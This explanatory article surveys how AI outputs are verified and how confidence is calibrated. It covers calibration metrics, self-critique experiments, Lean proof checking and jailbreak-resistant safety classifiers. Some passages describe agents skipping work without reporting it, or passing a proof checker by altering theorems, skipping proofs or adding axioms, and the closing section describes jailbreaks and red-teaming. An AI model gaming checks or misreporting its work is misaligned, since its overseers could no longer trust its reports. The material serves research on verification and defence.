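# Checking AI outputs outside the model that wrote them, and calibrating confidence in them

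## What it means to check an answer and to be well calibrated

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer people, and companies now also use such models to write software and operate computers. Their output is fluent whether or not it is right. Researchers who study verification look for ways to check that output before anyone relies on it. Those who study calibration test whether answers marked "90% sure" are right nine times out of ten.

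For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included "I don't know". Because the answers have nothing in common, anyone who compared them would grow suspicious, but a user who asked only one chatbot would not have that warning.

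A case like this requires deciding whether to accept the answer and putting a number on how far to trust it. The generator is the model that wrote the answer. The verifier judges the finished answer, and may be a person, a program, another model or the generator itself. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Choosing a cut-off turns confidence into a decision to accept or reject, but the decision alone doesn't show how often accepted answers are wrong.

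### Probable text and true text

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the words written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x*:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

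Longer answers score lower on this product simply because they have more tokens. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Researchers therefore often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. With or without the root, the score estimates how likely the words are to follow the question in text like the training data, so a true answer in unusual wording can score lower than a false answer in common wording.

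This difference is often harmless. In an example from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a good predictor gives both "sandwich" and "salad" a fair probability after "tuna", and either word is acceptable. The difference matters for birthdays. A model trained on thousands of biographies learns that a date follows "was born on", but any of 365 dates could fit. If the person's birthday appeared once or never in the training text, the patterns of the language don't make the right date more likely than the other 364.

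Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on errors. After the first stage of training, a model whose probabilities match its training text will get such arbitrary facts wrong at a rate of roughly at least the share of them that appeared exactly once in that text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training data was true. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the text mentions them so often. Later training can teach a model to withhold an answer, but not reliably. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

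The same analysis turns any language model into a judge that accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. It shows that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice this judge's error rate, minus two correction terms that are small for facts like birthdays. A model whose probabilities cannot separate true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones. The theorem covers only a judge that uses raw probabilities, so it does not settle whether the same model could judge better with more training or by rereading the finished answer.

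### How far the verifier stands from the generator

The least independent way to check an answer is to have the model that wrote it grade it in the same reply. A slightly more independent way is to give the finished answer to the same model in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with none of the earlier text. The model's judgment changes even though the network is the same. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software faults and rate their own work from 0 to 10, and used test suites to determine which patches worked. The models rated a working patch above a broken one about 89% of the time when they gave the rating in the same reply, 92% when they gave it one turn later, and 99% in a fresh context. Where the patch appeared in the conversation mattered, but telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect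 by itself.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found much the same in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed six open models identical answers to multiple-choice questions, once as the model's own message and once as the user's. The models' confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for it.

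A fresh context can also bring new information. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system for checking long tasks, gives the same model several attempts to compare, one narrow claim at a time to test, and a list of checks drawn from past failures. *VeriHarness* reports that blind spots remain where no check covers a required claim or the evidence cannot settle it.

Sibling models, from the same developer's family, come next, followed by models from other developers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements using 37 models on nine sets of problems. Verification across families raised the accuracy of accepted answers more than self-verification did, and the benefit shrank as the two models' solutions grew more alike. Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models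 share more of their mistakes when they have a developer or base architecture in common, and also when they are individually more accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is expected, because every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. But the paper's reference range for human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3, so the correlation between the models seems to go well beyond that effect.

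Besides general-purpose models, trained classifiers and programs can also check outputs. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score one thing, such as whether an answer is right or a request is dangerous. A program such as a proof checker or a plan validator can be sound, which means that it never accepts an output that breaks the rules it tests. Soundness covers only those rules, so a proof checker can still accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. Many programs offer weaker guarantees. *DualGauge* (2025) points out that scanners that search code for known security flaws both miss real ones and flag harmless code.

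A person checking an answer shares no training with the model, but has little time and tends to trust the answer more when it sounds confident. So a verifier's independence from the model helps, but it doesn't determine how much the verifier examines.

### A correct output can still be unsafe

A verifier also needs a specific question to answer, such as whether the output does what the user asked or whether it could do harm. The same output can pass one of these checks and fail the other.

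A program can work and still be insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six leading models 450 programming tasks built around common kinds of vulnerability, and tested the programs separately for function and security. Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked, but at most 25.1% both worked and were secure. For every model, about two thirds or more of the working code was therefore insecure. The tasks cover areas where mistakes are likely, so this proportion will not apply to all code. But users mostly check that a program works and seldom read its code, so most of these programs would pass their check.

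More tests of the same sort would not help much, because ordinary inputs never trigger the flaw, and even hostile inputs may not reveal it. *DualGauge* describes two programs that both return an error when someone requests a forbidden file. One refuses the request, while the other opens the file before failing. A verifier that sees only the output cannot tell them apart.

### A hundred answers

The survey *Confidence as Control*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, lists several sources of confidence estimates, including the model itself, agreement among repeated answers, a separate scorer, and outside evidence such as search results. To get an estimate from the model itself, one can read its token probabilities or ask it to state its confidence. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), GPT-3 answered arithmetic questions and added a confidence level such as "61%" or "medium".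 Stated confidence works with any model that produces text, while token probabilities require access that a developer may not give.

The tests are the same whatever the source. For example, in a set of 100 answers, 60 are right. A model gave 50 of the answers, the upper half, a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of those are right. It gave the other 50, the lower half, a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of those are right.

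Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. With *C* for confidence and *Z* for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), perfect calibration means Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C*) = *C*. Weather forecasters face the same demand: over all the days with a 30% forecast, it should rain on about 30%. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the *N* answers into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin *B*, and averages the gaps, weighting by size:

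$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Mean confidence is 0.9 in the upper half and 0.6 in the lower half, while accuracy is 0.8 and 0.4. The model is therefore overconfident in both halves, and its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. An error of this size is realistic. On the exam questions that Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense used, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had an ECE of 0.07 before it was trained as a chatbot and 0.17 afterwards.

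The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence *p* and outcome *z*:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - z_i)^2$$

Each right answer in the upper half adds 0.01 to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.81. In the lower half, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The total is 22.5, which divided by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.225, where lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. This also makes it usable as a reward in training.

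Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains AUROC as the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with half credit for ties. (Khullar and colleagues' percentages for working and broken patches were AUROCs.) Here there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,200 and ties in 1,000, so AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

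Now leave the answers alone and change only the labels.

| Confidence for upper / lower half | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 / 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Labels of 0.8 and 0.4 are perfectly calibrated and leave the ranking unchanged, since every pair of answers compares as it did before. The last row gives every answer the average accuracy, which is also perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting. Anyone who used ECE alone would prefer it to the original labels, even though those separate a better half of the answers from a worse half.

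The Brier score reflects the difference because it measures both calibration and resolution, which is how well the labels separate groups with more right answers from groups with fewer. It equals a calibration penalty, minus the resolution, plus a constant set by overall accuracy. For the original labels, that is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24. Relabelling removes the 0.025 penalty, but only better information about which answers are right can increase the 0.04 resolution.

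This also happens in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, a signal read from inside the network, and the consensus in a model's behaviour. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, yet the consensus signal had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. The question sets differed between signals, so the exact ratio deserves some caution. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the opposite pattern in several open models, which ranked their answers well but had a high ECE.

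Another weakness of ECE is that errors can cancel. If the upper half is labeled 0.7 and the lower half 0.5, each is off by 0.1, but when they are pooled in one wide bin, the measured error is zero. Something similar happens with real data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a classifier with an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall and 0.312 on those about dates and times. Small groups inflate ECE somewhat, but hardly by that much.

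Having only two confidence levels is not so artificial either. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight distinct confidence values across a whole dataset, and that more than half of its stated confidence values were exactly 95%.

### Answering only when confident

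In practice, confidence scores can be used for selective prediction, where a system answers when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains or hands the question on. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 keeps the upper half. This lowers coverage from 100% to 50% and risk from 40% to 20%, but it also withholds 20 right answers. No threshold lowers the risk below 20%, because the scores don't separate the 40 right answers in the upper half from the 10 wrong ones.

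Calibration matters for choosing the threshold. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and a right one earns 1, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 0.5 when *L* = 1. With the original labels, all 100 answers are above that threshold, and the score is 60 − 40 = 20. With the calibrated labels, only the upper half are, and the score is 40 − 10 = 30. Someone with the record could have found the better threshold under either set of labels, but someone without it has to take the numbers at face value.

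How many right answers a model loses by abstaining depends on its discrimination. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions. With an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, and Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the means to do much better. That may hold for obscure facts, but it does not hold for all tasks, since Khullar and colleagues measured 0.99 on software patches.

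Even a crude filter can be useful. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain whenever it judged its two answers inconsistent. Right answers fell from 49% of questions to 42%, while wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, judging by the published scores. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the filter lowers the model's score, so developers have little reason to publish other measures, and mostly they don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

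Researchers disagree about where the verdict on an answer and the confidence number should come from. Some think both should come from outside the generating model, from a program, a separate model or a person, because a model that checks itself is liable to repeat its own mistakes. Others think a model can learn to judge its own answers because checking is easier than generating. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) makes this argument about a model trained to grade its own attempts. A third group trusts neither kind of judge without evidence, and fits a statistical score to past answers already known to be right or wrong.

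## The case for a checker outside the generating model

Supporters of outside checking start by arguing that a model has the same blind spots when it checks an answer as when it wrote it. If a model gives a wrong birthday and then rereads it, it has only the same training to rely on, so the gap in its knowledge that caused the error can also keep it from detecting the error. Checking in a fresh context removes the influence of the earlier conversation but doesn't supply the missing date.

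Rewards make matters worse because developers train models partly by strengthening whatever behaviour earned a good score. If a model's own report of success counts towards the score, then reporting success becomes a way to earn it, and often an easier way than succeeding. The risk is greatest with agents, which are models that work through long tasks by running programs and editing files. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, used agents to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into a formal language, and they warn that an agent left alone may skip work without reporting it. Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026), in *Ax-Prover*, have one agent write proofs and another compile them. Both agents use the same compiling tool, but they kept the second because the first sometimes runs out of steps or stops early with errors still in the file. Neither case proves that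 reward caused the behaviour, but a check that ignores the generator's own report works whatever the cause.

Separation also makes a checker easier to maintain. Engineers can measure its error rates on thousands of outputs already known to be right or wrong, fix a fault and rerun the same tests without changing the generator. Breen and colleagues chose separate agents partly because they can improve or replace each one without disrupting the others. When the generator and checker are one network, every round of training changes both, and earlier test results for the checker may no longer hold.

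Some outside checkers also offer a guarantee that a language model can't, since any verdict from a language model has some chance of being wrong. A sound checker never accepts an answer that breaks the rules, even if an unreliable generator wastes time and money producing many of them.

### GPT-4 as a judge of its own plans

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) report the best-known experiments supporting this view in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They tested GPT-4-0613, a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, on four sets of 100 problems whose solutions a program can check exactly.

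In the Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. The puzzles came from the slow end of a list ordered by how long people need, and an algebra program checked the results. Graph colouring means colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points share a colour. A few lines of code can check each link for a shared colour. Blocksworld involves finding a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, and a plan validator called VAL checks whether each move is allowed and whether the last one reaches the goal. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the familiar words for objects and actions replaced by unrelated ones.

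Graph colouring is a fair test of the idea that checking is easier than generating, because finding a colouring can take a long search, while checking one takes a single pass over the links. Many researchers expected models to benefit from this difference, but Stechly and colleagues doubted it. They argued that if a model works by something like approximate retrieval of text it has seen, the computational difficulty of a task should hardly affect how well the model performs it.

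In their self-critique loop, GPT-4 proposed a solution. The program then showed GPT-4 the solution in a separate call and asked whether it was correct and, if not, what was wrong. If GPT-4 judged it correct, the loop stopped. Otherwise the program added the criticism to a prompt containing all earlier attempts and asked for a new solution. The loop ran for at most 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the GPT-4 critic with the sound checkers and varied how much the checkers revealed about each error.

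| Problems solved, out of 100 | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no checking | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 criticises itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker, verdict only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound checker, all errors named | not run | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Same question up to 15 times, sound checker | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
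| Same question up to 25 times, sound checker | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-critique lowered GPT-4's score in three of the four sets, and in graph colouring GPT-4 ended up failing nearly all the problems it had solved at the first attempt. With self-critique, the score rose only in Blocksworld, from 40 to 55. A sound checker raised the score in all four sets.

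The losses came mostly from GPT-4 rejecting correct answers. On a separate collection of prepared solutions, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. It also rejected 21% of correct Game of 24 answers and 15% of correct ordinary Blocksworld plans. In the loop, each of these rejections made GPT-4 replace a correct answer, with a false criticism to guide the replacement. GPT-4 made up many of these criticisms. When Stechly and colleagues showed it 100 correct colourings, in 72 cases it reported an error involving a link that wasn't in the network.

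Overall accuracy was misleading because most of the prepared solutions were wrong. GPT-4's verdicts were right for 72% of the prepared colourings and 80% of the Mystery Blocksworld plans, but a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 76% and 79%.

These results are weaker evidence for shared blind spots than supporters sometimes suppose. A verifier that shares the generator's flaws should accept wrong answers, but GPT-4 accepted only 6.5% of the wrong colourings and 0.5% of the wrong Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its highest rate of false acceptance, 19%, was in Blocksworld, where self-critique helped. Many of the prepared solutions were also random or deliberately damaged rather than GPT-4's own mistakes. The experiments show that GPT-4 was a poor judge of these tasks and that a poor judge can ruin good answers, but not that it judged poorly because it was judging its own answers.

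In an additional test, Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict. In the Game of 24, its verdicts went from 87% to 99% correct, and the self-critique loop then solved 32 problems instead of 3, close to the 38 solved with a sound checker. This took 17 times as many output tokens. The same instruction left graph colouring at 0, Blocksworld at 53 and Mystery Blocksworld at 5. Self-critique therefore did little harm once GPT-4 could judge a task well.

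Current models routinely reason at length before they answer, and later experiments have found that stronger models are useful verifiers on some tasks. The GPT-4 scores are therefore outdated, but a loop still fails in the same way when its verifier rejects good work.

### How much comes from trying again

A loop with a sound checker gives the generator both feedback and more attempts. To separate their effects, Stechly and colleagues removed the feedback. They sent GPT-4 the original question repeatedly, with no record of earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

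Fifteen attempts of this kind did about as well as detailed feedback in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, they gained 23 points over a single answer, compared with 33 for the best feedback condition. They also use much less compute, because the prompts don't grow with each round. With 25 attempts, the simple method did better than feedback in three of the four sets. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come largely from having enough guesses and a sound checker.

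That claim is slightly too strong for Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72. A message such as "this move is impossible because another block is on top" seems to help when the model can interpret the terms, and ordinary blocks are easier to interpret than disguised ones.

Extra attempts help little without a checker. Taking the most common of GPT-4's 15 answers gave scores of 6, 14, 42 and 4, almost the same as asking it once. The 15 often included a correct answer, but it was rarely the most common.

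Retrying with a checker works only if the generator eventually produces a right answer. If GPT-4 had had a 16% chance of success on every attempt at every colouring problem, 15 attempts would have solved 93% of them (1 − 0.84¹⁵). They actually solved 40%, so on many problems its chance must have been close to zero.

### Generate and test

Stechly and colleagues recommend building systems around this division of labour. Kambhampati's group had already given the design a name, LLM-Modulo. It works as follows:

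1. A program turns a formal description of the problem into a prompt.
2. The language model proposes a complete solution.
3. One or more critics outside the model test the solution against fixed rules.
4. If every critic accepts the solution, the system returns it and stops.
5. Otherwise the system asks again, with or without a description of the errors, and goes back to the second step.
6. If the attempts run out, the problem stays unsolved.

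In this design, the model proposes answers and a separate checker determines whether they are accepted. If the checker is sound, it accepts no wrong answers even when the model is almost always wrong, which is when imperfect verifiers do worst. Suppose a generator gets 5 answers in 100 right, roughly GPT-4's rate in the Game of 24, and an imperfect verifier makes errors at the rates GPT-4 showed on the prepared solutions. The verifier would accept about 4 of the 5 right answers and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones. About 10 of the 14 accepted answers would therefore be wrong, even though the verifier's verdicts are right about nine times out of ten.

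Stechly and colleagues expect problems outside puzzles to be checked by a collection of partial critics, each of which tests what it can. For a travel plan, one program might add up the cost while another looks for overlapping bookings. The system then treats agreement among the critics as verification. This is a weaker standard because, although each critic may be sound for its own rule, they can all accept a plan that fails if none of them tests whether the museum is open on Mondays.

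### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics has the most developed sound checkers. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small part of its code, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. Liu (2026) explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that readers need to trust only the kernel, so it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an erratic model wrote the proof.

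A proof checker can accept a file that doesn't prove the theorem someone set. In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes proofs about software for Rocq, a proof checker formerly called Coq. They do not count the agent's closing message as evidence of success, and they do not rely on the proof checker alone. An agent could change the theorem into an easier one and prove that, insert a command that skips a proof (which Rocq permits without reporting an error), or declare the difficult part to be a new axiom.

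Their acceptance procedure blocks each of these routes. It first runs Rocq on the whole project. It then compares the theorem with a copy saved before the agent began, and rejects the proof if the statement has changed. Finally, it searches the file for commands that skip proofs and the project for new axioms. These simple, fixed comparisons work for any generator, so the researchers could compare RAIN with general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

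The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much larger example of the same precautions. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no person could read that much and that Lean itself has had bugs. But Lean's kernel has versions in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

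One day later the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They checked an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

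The statement still had to be checked, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the proposition that Mathlib lists as the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had published that formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared. It therefore came from people with no part in the proof, and mathematicians had had time to examine it. To trust the result, a mathematician has to understand a short definition and the reasons to trust the checkers, but does not have to read the 17 million lines.

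Lean establishes that a theorem follows from the axioms, but people still have to explain why it does. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, was "super excited" by the result but noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

### When the formal statement and the intended one differ

Few theorems have a formal statement that experts agreed on in advance, so someone usually has to translate them from ordinary mathematical language, and increasingly a model does it. Mei and Douglas point out that the translation may change a sign, an index or a variable's range and still yield a statement that can be proved in Lean. They also note that the assumptions may contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so such a theorem is easy to prove but vacuous.

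In Mei and Douglas's own project, models missed a contradiction in the formal statement of a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. One model translated the statement back into English, and another judged the English faithful to the source. Only a review of the proof revealed that two of the assumptions couldn't both hold. Mei and Douglas now test for this mechanically by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiling the proof again. If it still compiles, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. Another program puts numbers into both sides of an equation and checks whether they agree.

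One test used 471 formal statements about special functions, some of them deliberately damaged. GPT-5.5, acting alone as judge, accepted 178 statements, of which 28 were wrong. The mechanical checks and two kinds of model review together accepted 105, of which 5 were still wrong. However, the combined method also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 alone. Lean cannot determine whether a formula means what its author intended.

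The dispute over the Navier-Stokes equations involves two further mismatches. These equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a solution can "blow up", meaning that the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that a solution can blow up when a suitable external force acts on the fluid. The release consisted of a paper and, according to Liu, about 230,000 lines of Lean.

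Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they give different arguments. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different method. Liu describes the dispute as being about whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They object that it provides no support for the written proof, whose intermediate results other mathematicians might want to reuse.

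In one example, researchers gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The statement is true, but the proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. A reader who saw only that the Lean version compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound. This happens because, in a generate-and-test loop, the model revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and Lean tests whether the attempt proves the theorem, not whether it follows the text it was meant to translate.

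Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem stands, and the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other.

Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the theorem was also not quite the one most experts had in mind. The official problem, written in 2000, explicitly allows an external force as one option. Most specialists had been working on the version without one, in which the fluid must blow up by itself. Soon after OpenAI's release, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method could never work without a contrived force. Howlett quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago,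 who considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem still open. According to Liu, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof for the version without a force in November. The mismatch arose because the wording people had agreed on in 2000 was broader than the question most of them wanted answered, not because of an error in Lean or in the formal statement.

### Where the rules run out

The main objection to this view is that sound checkers are precise but cover very little, because they exist only where somebody can write correctness down as rules. No such rules cover most of what people ask of language models, such as a fair summary or wise advice. Rules can check only part of even a factual answer. A program can establish that a cited article exists and contains the quoted sentence, but the sentence can easily fail to support the claim, and deciding whether it does takes judgment.

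Supporters can reply that rules cover a growing area, because models have made formal work much cheaper. Mei and Douglas formalised around 1,000 entries of their reference work, about a tenth of the whole, in two person-months. RAIN, running on an inexpensive model, proved 91 of 100 theorems sampled from real software projects, with one attempt at each. Proofs matter for code because they can cover every input, while tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. A program that opens a forbidden file before returning an error would pass many tests, but no one could prove that it never opens the file.

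Someone still has to decide that "never opens the file" is the right thing to prove, but a sound checker can greatly reduce how much people have to judge. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to judge one definition instead of 17 million lines. The reduction is smaller for software, where a full specification may be long, and there is none for a question like what PGGB stands for.

Outside that area, external verifiers are not sound. Developers use trained classifiers to screen requests and replies for danger, and language models to check proofs written in ordinary prose. Engineers can still test and repair such verifiers separately from the generator, and a verifier trained on different data may not share the generator's blind spots. But it will accept some wrong outputs and reject some right ones, as GPT-4 did with its colourings, and engineers have to measure whether it makes these errors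 less often than the generator would when checking itself.

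## Safety checks placed outside the model

People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer dangerous requests it was trained to refuse, so developers also add trained classifiers as safety filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, collected several thousand jailbreak attempts aimed at information about chemical weapons. 86% of them succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with refusal training but no filter. The researchers had already discarded attempts that failed on a model with no refusal training, so a typical attempt would succeed less often.

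Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and a jailbreak exploits the conflict between those aims. A classifier only has to sort text into permitted and forbidden, so it doesn't have that conflict. An attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model.

The filter can be useful without catching every harmful answer. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs a detailed, correct answer for nearly all of them. In a simplified calculation by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting one for every step of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But a jailbreak that works on one question may well work on the next, so the researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field.

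### From written rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic's filter starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden items include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the permitted items include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Without permitted examples, a classifier could learn to block anything that mentions chemicals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available filter built in a similar way, lists journalism, victim support and defensive analysis among the uses to preserve. The filter's developers also generate harmless examples that match harmful ones in topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent.

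A language model without refusal training then writes questions for every category, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, have a model invent new jailbreaks, and mix in ordinary harmless conversations. They use all of this to train two classifiers, which are themselves small or medium-sized language models. The first scores the user's prompt. The second reads the answer as it appears and estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token *t* where the highest score so far passes a threshold θ:

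$$\max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau) > \theta$$

*z* is the classifier's raw score, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.5 and the scores after each of the first four tokens would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the system stops at the third token. The fourth score can't reverse that decision, so the formula uses the maximum. Training on the maximum from the start tends to be unstable, so Sharma and colleagues begin with the score at each token and gradually move to the maximum.

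The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds on conversations of known type and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on the share of harmless requests refused.

### Blocked attacks and refused requests

Developers set the threshold of an early prototype for safety alone. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, and the researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions that were even half as full as an unguarded model's. One report had seemed to, because of a fault in the software around the filter. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, which made it impractical to use.

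To make a usable version, the researchers switched to a smaller classifier, expanded the permitted list and reset the thresholds. This version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations) on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and by more on questions about chemistry. The filter added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. But this version faced only a fixed set of attacks, and people had attacked only the prototype. The evidence that the filter withstands determined people therefore came from a different system than the evidence that it adds few refusals.

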